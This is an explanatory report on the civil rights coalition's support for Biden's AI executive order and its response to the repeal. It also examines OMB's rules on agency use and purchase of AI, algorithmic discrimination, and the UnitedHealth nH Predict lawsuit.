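# The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights on the repeal of Executive Order 14110

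## What was Executive Order 14110, and why did the Leadership Conference support it?

Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was President Joe Biden's main directive on artificial intelligence. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). The tasks ranged from easing visas for AI researchers to checking whether the government's software treated people unfairly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups that had pressed Biden for such an order, called the repeal a mistake.

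### The coalition and its case for binding rules

Thirty organisations founded the Leadership Conference in 1950 because they believed no single group could win the fight for civil rights. The Leadership Conference's *The Coalition* lists the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO union federation, disability and immigrant groups, and AARP, the lobby for older Americans, among its current members. According to The Leadership Conference's *About Us*, the coalition has more than 240 national member organisations and has coordinated national lobbying for every major civil rights law since 1957. Its tax status allows it to campaign for legislation, while a sister body, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, handles research and public education. Maya Wiley led the coalition both when Biden signed the order and when Trump revoked it.

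On 7 September 2023, The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2023) announced the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, a hub for advocacy, publications and meetings on AI. The Fund also named Alondra Nelson as a senior adviser to Wiley. Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had led the office's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document released in October 2022. Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) lists the blueprint's five principles as safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Wiley praised the blueprint on its release but warned, in The Leadership Conference's *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination*, that everything would depend on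 how governments put it into practice.

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats a legally protected group worse, or produces worse results for it, whether or not anyone intended this. The best-known example comes from *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. They examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scored defendants in Broward County, Florida, on how likely they were to reoffend. Its questions did not cover race, but among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true when recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups, so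 the dispute is partly about which kind of error a fair score should equalise.

Under disparate impact, an older doctrine in American law, a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. In an employment case, a worker first shows that a hiring test excludes a protected group at a markedly higher rate. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by identifying a less unequal alternative that would serve as well. The doctrine suits software because there may be no biased decision-maker to find. However, it applies only where a statute or regulation provides for it, and the COMPAS figures illustrate unequal effects without establishing a legal violation.

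In August 2023, while the Biden administration was preparing the order, the Leadership Conference and eight other groups wrote to the White House. The copy on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, is dated 3 August, but the coalition publicised the letter on 4 August and has since referred to it by that date. The signatories also included the NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

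The central demand of The Leadership Conference's *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order* was that Biden make the AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies, their contractors and recipients of federal grants. Agencies would have to stop using any system that fell short. Before funding, buying or using a system, they would have to ensure that it had protections against discrimination, including representative data, an independent impact assessment with results in plain language, and testing for disparities before and after launch. The signatories wanted agencies' plans within 90 days and full implementation within a year. They opposed any exemption for police or national security bodies, arguing that biased systems in law enforcement and the courts can do severe harm, especially to immigrants and communities of color, and that state, local and foreign governments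 would be closely watching what the federal government did.

The groups made two main arguments in their letter. The first was that "AI systems that are biased are broken and not fit for purpose," so testing for discrimination is part of testing whether a product works. The second was that the federal government's rules for its own purchases would shape what vendors build for everyone else, because it is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology.

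Business groups objected to that reach. Two weeks later Tom Quaadman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, replied to the calls for a mandate in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023). He argued that a mandate would weaken the country against foreign competitors, that officials had drafted the blueprint without adequate consultation, and that the blueprint was labeled a white paper, not government policy. The letter's signatories, by contrast, had praised a year of extensive engagement with industry and civil society. Quaadman was right that the blueprint was not government policy, and the coalition had written its letter for that reason.

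### What an executive order can do

Biden acted by executive order because Congress had not agreed on legislation, as analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to the officials who work for him. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress, that an order has the force of law only where the president draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives him. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it at once, for any reason and without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written its terms into a statute.

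The order also created no right that any party could enforce in court against the United States, a standard disclaimer that appears in the closing provisions of the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). If a government algorithm wrongly denied someone a benefit, she could not sue an agency for ignoring Biden's instructions. She could still sue under any civil rights statute that covered her case, because those statutes did not depend on the order.

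### What the order required

For the Leadership Conference the most important passage was in section 10, on the government's own use of AI. Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, 150 days to issue guidance. It had to include "required minimum risk-management practices" for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and to name specific uses that agencies must presume to fall in that class. Biden listed practices for OMB to draw on:

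- consulting the public and assessing the quality of the data
- assessing and mitigating "disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination"
- giving notice that AI is in use, and monitoring it once it is running
- offering human review and a remedy to people whom a decision harms

The order didn't define either term in the second item, and the whole list applied only "where appropriate", which left OMB much discretion. OMB exercised that discretion in memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024. Each agency also had to appoint a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for managing the risks.

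These rules bound agencies and affected companies mainly through procurement. OMB was to recommend how agencies should apply the practices to AI they bought, and to find a way to align contracts with its guidance. Section 10 imposed no duties on vendors that sold nothing to the government.

Section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", and the health provisions of section 8 assigned further work to various departments. The deadlines below are based on the number of days Biden allowed for each task.

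| Area | Who had to act | Task and deadline | Force outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Attorney General | Convene the heads of federal civil rights offices (28 January 2024); report to the president on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, policing and prisons (29 October 2024) | None; the report was to recommend best practices to police |
| Public benefits | Department of Health and Human Services; Department of Agriculture | A plan and guidance, respectively, on automated systems in benefit programmes (27 April 2024) | Addressed to the state and local bodies that run the programmes; no new penalties |
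| Hiring | Department of Labor | Guidance for federal contractors on non-discrimination when they hire with AI (29 October 2024) | Advice to contractors on non-discrimination |
| Housing | Department of Housing and Urban Development | Guidance on tenant screening and on digital advertising of housing and credit (27 April 2024) | Explained duties that landlords and advertisers already had |
| Credit | Federal Housing Finance Agency; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Encouragement to consider making the firms they regulate check lending and appraisal models for bias (no deadline) | None unless the regulators chose to act |
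| Health | Department of Health and Human Services | An AI task force (28 January 2024), then a strategic plan within a year; a programme to track clinical errors from AI (29 October 2024) | None directly; the error programme worked with voluntary patient safety organisations |

The order's wording was weakest on credit because Biden's definition of "agency" left out the independent regulators. Congress has partly insulated them from the president's control, so he could only encourage them to act. Harris and Jaikaran note that the order set no deadlines for tasks of this kind.

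The order's provisions on public benefits came closest to how the coalition wanted ordinary claimants to be treated. The health department's plan had to promote telling recipients when an automated system was in use, checking regularly for unjust denials, and letting people appeal to a human reviewer. The agriculture department's guidance had to let auditors examine the logic behind individual decisions. Biden also told agencies to use their civil rights offices to combat unlawful discrimination from the use of AI in federal programmes, but he excluded the agencies' civil and criminal enforcement work.

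In health care, the task force's plan was to cover the use of data broken down by population group, so that developers and hospitals could see whether a tool worked worse for some patients. The error-tracking programme was to record harm "through bias or discrimination" along with other clinical mistakes. Biden also asked the department to consider ways to help federally funded providers understand how existing non-discrimination law applies to AI. That law already covered these providers before the order and continued to cover them afterwards.

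Outside these sections, the order did bind private companies directly. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a statute on national defence supplies, to have the Commerce Department require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results.

### A real step forward, but not the only one

The order gave the signatories of the August letter part of what they had asked for. They had suggested a White House council to coordinate work on AI, and Biden created one. They had asked for fuller public inventories of the AI systems that agencies use, and he told OMB to issue yearly instructions on the inventories and expand the reporting on risk. He also expected agencies to test for discrimination. But he did not make the AI Bill of Rights binding, and instead treated it as a source of practices for OMB to adapt. He exempted AI in national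 security systems from the section 10 guidance and left it to a separate memorandum, although the signatories had wanted no exemption. Contractors got guidance on hiring, and grant recipients had no general duty to follow the AI Bill of Rights.

On 30 October, in The Leadership Conference's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step*, Wiley called the order "a real step forward" that must not be the only one. She welcomed its attention to communities of color, women, disabled people, older adults and workers, and said the administration had taken civil rights groups' concerns seriously. She said the country still needed Congress to pass comprehensive civil rights legislation, including protection against "unintentional, group based harms", which is close to a lay description of disparate impact. She did not mention that a later president could revoke the order. A statute would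 have dealt with that weakness too, and could have placed duties on private companies that section 7 did not.

Nelson also endorsed the order, calling it a meaningful step towards making the AI Bill of Rights "the architecture for federal regulation". She was hardly an independent observer, since she advised the coalition and the order drew on her own blueprint. But her endorsement shows that the coalition saw the order as a way to bring the blueprint's principles into agencies' daily work while the harder fight for legislation continued.

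### The repeal

Congress had not written EO 14110 into law when Trump took office, so he could revoke it by executive order. He did so on 20 January 2025 in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. EO 14110 is one line in the list. The opening statement of reasons criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Trump also revoked two orders that section 7 of EO 14110 had relied on, one on racial equity across government and one on policing. He told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review what agencies had done under all the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

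Trump gave his reasons specific to AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January and the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. He described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His stated policy was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He ordered three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110 and identify whatever conflicted with that policy. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose doing so, where the law allowed. He gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise M-24-10 and its companion on buying AI, M-24-18, "as necessary" to fit the new policy.

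## What did the Leadership Conference say about the repeal, and was it right?

Maya Wiley responded to the repeal on 21 January 2025 in a Leadership Conference statement headed "Abuse of Power Reigns". Only one paragraph, of five sentences, was about AI. She began with Trump's pardons for the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, then turned to his orders on immigration, gender, diversity programmes and online misinformation, and near the end criticised his cancellation of a Biden order on drug costs. The coalition appears to have issued no separate statement on the AI repeal that month. Wiley did not mention AI in the Leadership Conference's *Trump Executive Order Attempts to Reverse Civil Rights and Drive Division*, her response to Trump's order of 21 January against diversity programmes.

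In her paragraph on AI, Wiley called Biden's order "a necessary step to protect people against discriminatory AI systems". She argued that the government, as one of the largest consumers of AI, has a responsibility to set the standard for everyone who builds or uses it. She called the repeal "an incredible mistake" that would let companies "run unchecked", and said that without safeguards on AI in federal agencies, people could unfairly lose access to housing, health care, financial aid and other essentials. Her one example was Gene Lokken, an elderly man whose insurer had stopped paying for his care.

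### What lapsed and what survived

Biden's instructions to federal agencies lost their force on 20 January, but the repeal did not undo the work agencies had already finished. Every dated task in the order's civil rights section was due by the end of October 2024, and published guidance stood until an official withdrew it. Commentators were therefore cautious, and some days later National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* described the full impact as still unclear. A law firm's alert to clients, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), turned straight to how the new administration would handle individual projects.

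On the same day, Trump also revoked an obvious fallback, Executive Order 14091. In that February 2023 order on racial equity, Biden had told agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. The remaining federal measures rested on other authority.

| Measure | Source of its force | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's directions to agencies on AI | EO 14110 | Ended at once |
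| Direction to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination | EO 14091 | Ended at once |
| OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI | OMB's own authority, partly under statute | Stayed until OMB replaced them in April 2025 |
| Agencies' AI use case inventories | A Trump order of December 2020; the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 | Continued |
| OMB's duty to issue guidance on AI | AI in Government Act of 2020 | Continued |
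| Bans on discrimination in employment, housing and credit | Civil rights statutes | Continued, though federal enforcement narrowed from April 2025 |

The AI in Government Act complicates Wiley's claim that the order was necessary. Congress had already told OMB to advise agencies on best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory bias in AI, so OMB had to address the subject under any president. Biden wanted to go further and require minimum practices, but a new administration could drop those requirements without going back to Congress. Wiley was right that the repeal put something important at risk, but it was the requirement that agencies follow the safeguards, not all federal policy on biased AI.

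### Were companies left unchecked?

The repeal removed no rule against discrimination for most companies, because the order had not imposed one on them. A landlord who screened tenants with software, or a bank that scored borrowers, had the same legal obligations the day after the repeal as the day before. The repeal did ease some indirect pressure on companies, which had come from guidance on existing law and the prospect of stricter terms in federal contracts.

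That guidance soon began to disappear. On 27 January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, took its material on AI and hiring off its website. The material included a 2023 document that explained how to check hiring software for disparate impact and warned employers that they could be liable for a tool they had bought from someone else. The commission had issued the document before Biden signed EO 14110, so the repeal did not require its removal. The underlying statute had not changed, but employers no longer had the agency's plain account of how it applied to software.

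Trump's order on diversity programmes did more damage to the rules on contractors' use of AI than his repeal of the AI order did. The diversity order rescinded a 1965 order against discrimination in federal contracting, on which the Labor Department had largely based its 2024 guidance to contractors on hiring with AI. Wiley protested strongly against the rescission in her statement on diversity, but she did not connect it to AI.

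The larger change came on 23 April 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. He made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible, told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and told the attorney general to begin repealing the relevant regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination in federally funded programmes. But he could not repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also covers it. A rejected job applicant or tenant can therefore still sue over a biased algorithm without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

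People who depend on federally funded services are in a weaker position. A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from suing over disparate impact under the Title VI regulations, so only the government can enforce them. If a state benefits system wrongly rejects Black claimants more often than white ones, and nobody can show the discrimination was intentional, the claimants need federal officials to act, but the president has told those officials to give such cases the lowest priority.

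States could fill part of the gap with their own laws, but the administration has tried to prevent that. Trump signed an order against state and local AI laws on 11 December 2025, and The Leadership Conference (2025) responded that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt to block such laws. An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself. "Run unchecked" was therefore wrong as a description of the law on the day Wiley said it, but it has been much more accurate as a prediction about federal enforcement, mainly because of decisions Trump made after the repeal.

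### The case of Gene Lokken

Wiley said that UnitedHealthcare had refused Lokken lifesaving care "because an algorithm inexplicably determined he wasn't worth it". According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in the lawsuit led by his estate, Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and fractured his leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal health insurance programme for older people. He entered a nursing facility as a hospice resident, then improved enough to begin physical therapy. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying that more days were not medically necessary, although the therapist's notes still recorded paralysis and weakness.

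The family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month, or roughly $150,000 in all, until Lokken died in the facility on 17 July 2023. On this account, the company refused to pay for his care, and he received it for another year because his relatives could find the money. The alleged wrong is serious, but the plaintiffs do not attribute his death to the refusal, so the word "lifesaving" goes further than their account of him.

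The algorithm is nH Predict, a product of UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, and estimates how long the patient will need care. The plaintiffs allege that the company let these estimates override doctors, gave staff a target of keeping nursing stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the estimates.

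In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group replies that nH Predict is a planning tool. The company's care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists in cases like the plaintiffs', may approve coverage but may not deny it. Only physicians can deny coverage, and the company says they decide each case individually, without relying on the prediction. But it also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's need for care. The software could therefore influence when a patient's coverage comes into question, even if a doctor makes every denial.

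Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the plaintiffs take their much-publicized "90% error rate" from the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the figure cannot show how often the software errs across all patients. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source is a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. Potter reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Reversals on that scale are good evidence of bad initial decisions, but they don't show whether an algorithm, a doctor or a company target was responsible.

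A Senate investigation offers more direct evidence against UnitedHealthcare. It found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, a finding Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March. Because the company introduced a new reviewer and new software together, the finding doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the software.

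The court has not yet decided what happened. In February 2025, three weeks after Wiley's statement, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two claims about the insurance contract proceed. One is that the company broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the other is that it failed to act in good faith. Elkins later ordered the company to produce records going back to 2017, including documents on its internal AI review board, but not the program's source code. She left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for a later stage.

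In its September 2026 *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, UnitedHealth Group (2026) again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, meaning that it had not yet allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other patients. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose other changes. Georgetown Law also lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

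Even if the plaintiffs prove everything they allege, the case does not fit Wiley's point well. They do not argue that nH Predict treated one protected group worse than another, so the dispute is more about opaque automated decisions and broken promises than about discrimination. UnitedHealthcare also stopped paying for Lokken's care 15 months before Biden signed EO 14110. Signing it earlier would not have prevented this, because the order placed no direct duty on private insurers.

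The rules that do bind such insurers come from Medicare law. In April 2023, before the order, the agency that runs Medicare required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances. In February 2024, it told insurers that they could use an algorithm to assist a decision but still had to meet that standard. Neither rule depended on EO 14110. Lokken's case supports an argument for enforceable limits on automated decisions, but it's a poor example of a protection lost on 20 January.

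### The administration's case for repeal

The White House cited the burden on innovation and ideological bias as reasons for its change of policy. In its fact sheet on EO 14179, it said Biden's order imposed unnecessary and burdensome requirements on companies that develop and deploy AI. Trump wanted an AI Action Plan in its place, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

The first reason has some merit as an objection to the reporting duty on developers of powerful models. It is a much weaker objection to the provisions the Leadership Conference cared about, which applied mainly to agencies, though a vendor might have had to pay for tests to win a federal contract. Wiley and the White House, from opposite sides, both wrote as if the order had controlled private companies' use of AI far more tightly than it did.

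The second reason is a direct objection to the civil rights provisions. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order partly because it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the development of AI. The objection draws on an older legal argument, which Justice Antonin Scalia made in a 2009 case about a firefighters' promotion exam. He argued that officials who must avoid unequal results have to consider the race of the people affected and may change a decision because of it, which is itself a form of discrimination. Trump argued similarly in his April 2025 order that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses into racial balancing. For software, the worry is that requiring developers to reduce disparities will mean requiring them to adjust the answers until the groups get equal results.

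The Leadership Conference (2025) answered the charge of bias that July, when Trump issued an order on federal purchases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. "There is no such thing as woke AI," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the coalition's Center for Civil Rights and Technology. She distinguished between AI that discriminates and AI that works for real people. Her answer is good when a system fails one group because its developers had too little data about that group. Better data then makes the product more accurate without disadvantaging anyone else.

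That answer is weaker in disputes like the one over COMPAS, which are about what counts as fair. Greater accuracy can't settle them, and a government that chooses one measure of fairness is making a value judgment, as the conservatives say. But leaving the software alone is a value judgment too. Disparate-impact law also doesn't demand equal results, since an employer can defend a job-related test. The conservative objection is a reason to define the required tests carefully, but it doesn't justify failing to look for disparities at all. Trump had not gone that far in his first term. In an order that National Law Review quotes, he told agencies to use AI while "protecting privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, and American values".

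### The government's own systems

Wiley's argument about the government itself was stronger. The administration shares her premise that federal purchasing can set a standard for the market, though it disagrees with her about what the standard should contain. In the July 2025 order, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his own principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which makes sense only if he expects vendors to respond to what the government will buy.

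Her warning about housing, health care and financial aid was also more careful than her remark about companies. She said that people "could" lose access if agencies used AI without safeguards. On 21 January those safeguards were still in place, because M-24-10 remained in force and had required agencies to follow its minimum practices since December 2024. The warning applied to decisions that federal agencies make or support with AI, such as those on veterans' care. It applied less to private landlords or state-run benefit offices. For the federal decisions the danger was real, because OMB could now remove the practices as easily as it had imposed them. Trump ordered a revision two days after her statement, and in March the coalition wrote to OMB about what it should keep.

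## What did the Leadership Conference want OMB to require of federal agencies?

Most of the rules that the coalition wanted OMB to keep were in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the memorandum known as M-24-10. Shalanda Young, OMB's director under Biden, issued the memo on 28 March 2024. Under it, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to complete a set of minimum practices for any AI that affected people's rights or safety. After that date, they had to stop using any such system that did not comply, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

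Such rules have to suit very different systems. Friedler and Selbst note in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) that federal agencies use AI for tasks ranging from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while at the White House, so she is not a neutral judge of its merits, but agencies do use AI for tasks this varied. OMB wrote general instructions and left agencies to work out the details.

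### A hypothetical fraud model

Suppose a federal benefits agency uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and delays payment on each flagged claim until someone has investigated it. The model wrongly flags 8% of honest claims from one racial group and 14% from another. The agency doesn't know about this disparity yet. The example is hypothetical, but the steps are those of M-24-10.

The agency first decides whether the model is rights-impacting AI. Young's definition covered AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. She also listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, including detecting fraud against government services. The agency's Chief AI Officer could overturn the presumption only with a documented risk assessment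 of the particular system and a report to OMB within 30 days. Even very simple statistical models counted as AI, but programs that only applied rules written by people, such as flagging every claim above a fixed sum, did not.

The agency then completes an impact assessment, which records what the model is for, how the agency will measure the benefit, who could suffer if the model fails, and where the data came from. The agency may not see the gap at this stage, but it might see the cause. If the developers trained the model on past investigations, and investigators used to look harder at group B, the model will have learned that habit along with the signs of fraud. Young told agencies to consider whether unrepresentative data could produce unequal outcomes, and whether a model could use a detail such as a ZIP code as a proxy for race.

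Next, the agency tests the model in conditions as close as possible to actual use. If a vendor won't share the code, staff can submit claims and study the results. An overall error rate could hide a difference between groups. If nine in ten honest claims come from group A, the model wrongly flags 8.6% of all honest claims, which is close to group A's rate alone.

The agency should find the gap when it checks for unequal effects. For rights-impacting AI, it had to compare the model's performance across demographic groups and look for "significant disparities". To calculate the 8% and 14% figures, it must thoroughly investigate a sample of claims, including some that the model passed, and know which group each claimant belongs to. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), the office's reply to comments on the draft, records concerns that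 paperwork and privacy rules would make such demographic data hard to obtain. OMB judged that changing those rules was beyond the memorandum's scope, and concentrated on what agencies could do with data they already had. An agency that had never recorded claimants' race could therefore miss the gap.

Young also did not define a significant disparity, so two agencies could reach different conclusions from the same results. Honest claimants in group B are 75% more likely to be flagged than those in group A, which sounds serious. The gap sounds much smaller when described as the model correctly passing 92% of honest claims from group A and 86% from group B.

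If this agency treats the gap as significant, it must reduce any disparity that leads to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that makes the government treat people less equitably. It could remove the proxies for race, or retrain the model on a random sample of fully investigated claims, and then test again.

**Independent review.** Before launch, someone who had not helped develop the model had to review the assessment and test results and judge whether the benefits outweighed the risks. This gave the agency a second chance to notice that its testers had reported only the 8.6%. However, the reviewer could come from the same agency, such as its Chief AI Officer or another office. The agency also had to consult affected communities. It did not need to consult the people it was investigating, but OMB suggested consulting civil society groups or outside experts instead.

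**Monitoring.** Once the model is in use, the agency must keep checking it for discrimination, and people must review and retest the system at least once a year. A gap the agency closed before launch can reopen if the vendor updates the model or the mix of claimants changes.

**Notice and appeal.** If the model leads to an adverse decision, the agency must tell the claimant about the decision, how to contact the agency and any right to appeal. It must also offer timely human reconsideration where practicable. An honest claimant in group B could clear her name this way, but she could not discover the gap because she would see only her own case. Agencies generally had to let people choose a human alternative to rights-impacting AI where practicable, but OMB exempted systems that agencies used only against fraud.

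A Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system by finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The benefits agency might argue that prompt notices would tip off fraudsters. Even with a waiver, the agency would have had to give any notice that the Constitution or a statute required.

If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for its decisions. This requirement was narrower than the duty to reduce disparities, because a six-point gap might be unfair without being illegal. Young also told agencies to stop using any system whose risks to rights remained above "an acceptable level", but she let them decide what was acceptable.

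Nobody outside the government could enforce any of this, because M-24-10 created no rights for the public. Some commenters on the draft wanted OMB to make budget approval depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and would not commit in advance to that penalty.

### The requests of December 2023

OMB (2023) published the draft of M-24-10 on 1 November, two days after Biden signed EO 14110, and received 208 written submissions. One was *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023), which The Leadership Conference and 38 other organisations signed on 5 December. They called the draft's requirements "appropriate and reasonable" and urged OMB not to dilute them. In particular, they wanted agencies to keep considering disparate impact.

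The signatories' first request was about waivers. Under the draft, a waiver lasted for as long as the agency used the system, and the Chief AI Officer could grant it without another official's approval. The signatories had good reason to want a check on this power, because the officer's job also included promoting AI within the agency.

| What the coalition asked for | What the final M-24-10 contained |
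|---|---|
| Limits on waivers, including an appeal to another senior official | The same grounds for a waiver and no appeal, but officers had to assess the context of use and could not delegate the decision |
| Expiry dates for waivers | No expiry dates, but officers had to certify each year that every waiver was still valid |
| Publication of waivers | A public summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, where law and policy allowed |
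| A way for the public to nominate systems as rights-impacting | No nomination process; agencies had to consult affected communities about systems already in the category |
| Coverage of federal grants, especially to state and local governments | No requirement; OMB encouraged agencies to consider the practices when setting criteria for grants |
| Funded civil rights offices | No dedicated money; the largest agencies had to include civil rights officials on their AI governance boards |

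Publication was the Leadership Conference's clearest success, though other commenters had asked for it too. It let outsiders see which safeguards an agency had set aside and why.

OMB's refusal on grants mattered most because, as the signatories pointed out, state and local governments make most decisions about public benefits. If a state office ran the hypothetical fraud model with federal money, M-24-10 would not have required any of the steps above. OMB replied that the two statutes behind the memorandum, like Biden's order, were about agencies' own use of AI. That is a reasonable reading of its instructions, but it left out many of the people the coalition was most worried about.

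The lack of a nomination process left a smaller gap. Agencies had to consult the public about a system only after classing it as rights-impacting, so people harmed by a system that an agency had wrongly left out had no set way to challenge that decision. Funding was largely outside OMB's power because Congress decides what agencies can spend. Young told agency heads to consider what resources they needed and to request more through the budget process if necessary.

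The signatories had also asked for guidance on what test results would count as fair. OMB did not set any such limits, so the hypothetical agency has to decide for itself whether 8% and 14% are too far apart.

Many other commenters thought the draft's deadline of 1 August 2024 was too soon, and OMB moved it to 1 December, so the practices had been mandatory for only seven weeks when Trump took office. Agencies could also ask OMB for up to another year for systems that could not comply in time. This left little opportunity to learn whether the rules worked before the new administration began revising them.

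Wiley welcomed the final text on the day OMB issued it. In The Leadership Conference's *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future*, she called it "an important step" and said she was pleased to see the civil rights community's priorities in it. She did not mention the requests OMB had turned down. Her statement that the guidance "extends existing civil rights protections" was somewhat overstated, since it gave nobody a new right to sue. But it did require agencies to look for discrimination that individual claimants could not detect, which existing law often leaves to the people harmed. Wiley promised that civil rights groups would monitor how agencies carried out the guidance, and said the coalition would seek legislation on commercial uses of AI.

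### Buying AI from vendors

An agency that buys a model can carry out these checks only if the vendor cooperates. The Leadership Conference and seven other groups addressed this problem on 29 April 2024 in *Center for Civil Rights and Technology's Comments to OMB on AI Procurement*. They wanted vendors to test their products on diverse data, audit them regularly for bias and report any harm promptly. Agencies would get access to the data and models they needed for their own tests, and would use third-party audits to check vendors' compliance. Contracts would set benchmarks for reducing harm, backed by financial penalties, termination or legal action.

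OMB issued its procurement rules that autumn in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). Young signed the memo on 24 September, and the White House announced it on 3 October (*OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government*, 2024). The rules came close to the coalition's position on testing and access. For rights-impacting AI, contracts had to give agencies enough access and time to test a system in real conditions, or agencies could require vendors to supply detailed results regularly. Where appropriate, vendors also had to provide the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination or an equivalent outside evaluation. Contracts could not forbid agencies from disclosing their own test results. For example, a vendor of the fraud model could not have used its contract to stop the agency from publishing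 the 8% and 14% figures.

Young told agencies to require vendors, as far as practicable, to disclose any serious incident within 72 hours or a time suited to the incident's severity. She did not make outside audits a general requirement, but an agency could ask for a third-party evaluation in place of a vendor's own bias tests.

The coalition got less of what it wanted on penalties. To address poor performance, Young advised agencies to consider financial incentives for improvement, standards that a new version must meet before release, and a duty to return to the old version if the new one failed, but she did not list fines. Vendors still had a commercial reason to cooperate, because an agency had to stop using a rights-impacting product if the agency could not carry out the required practices.

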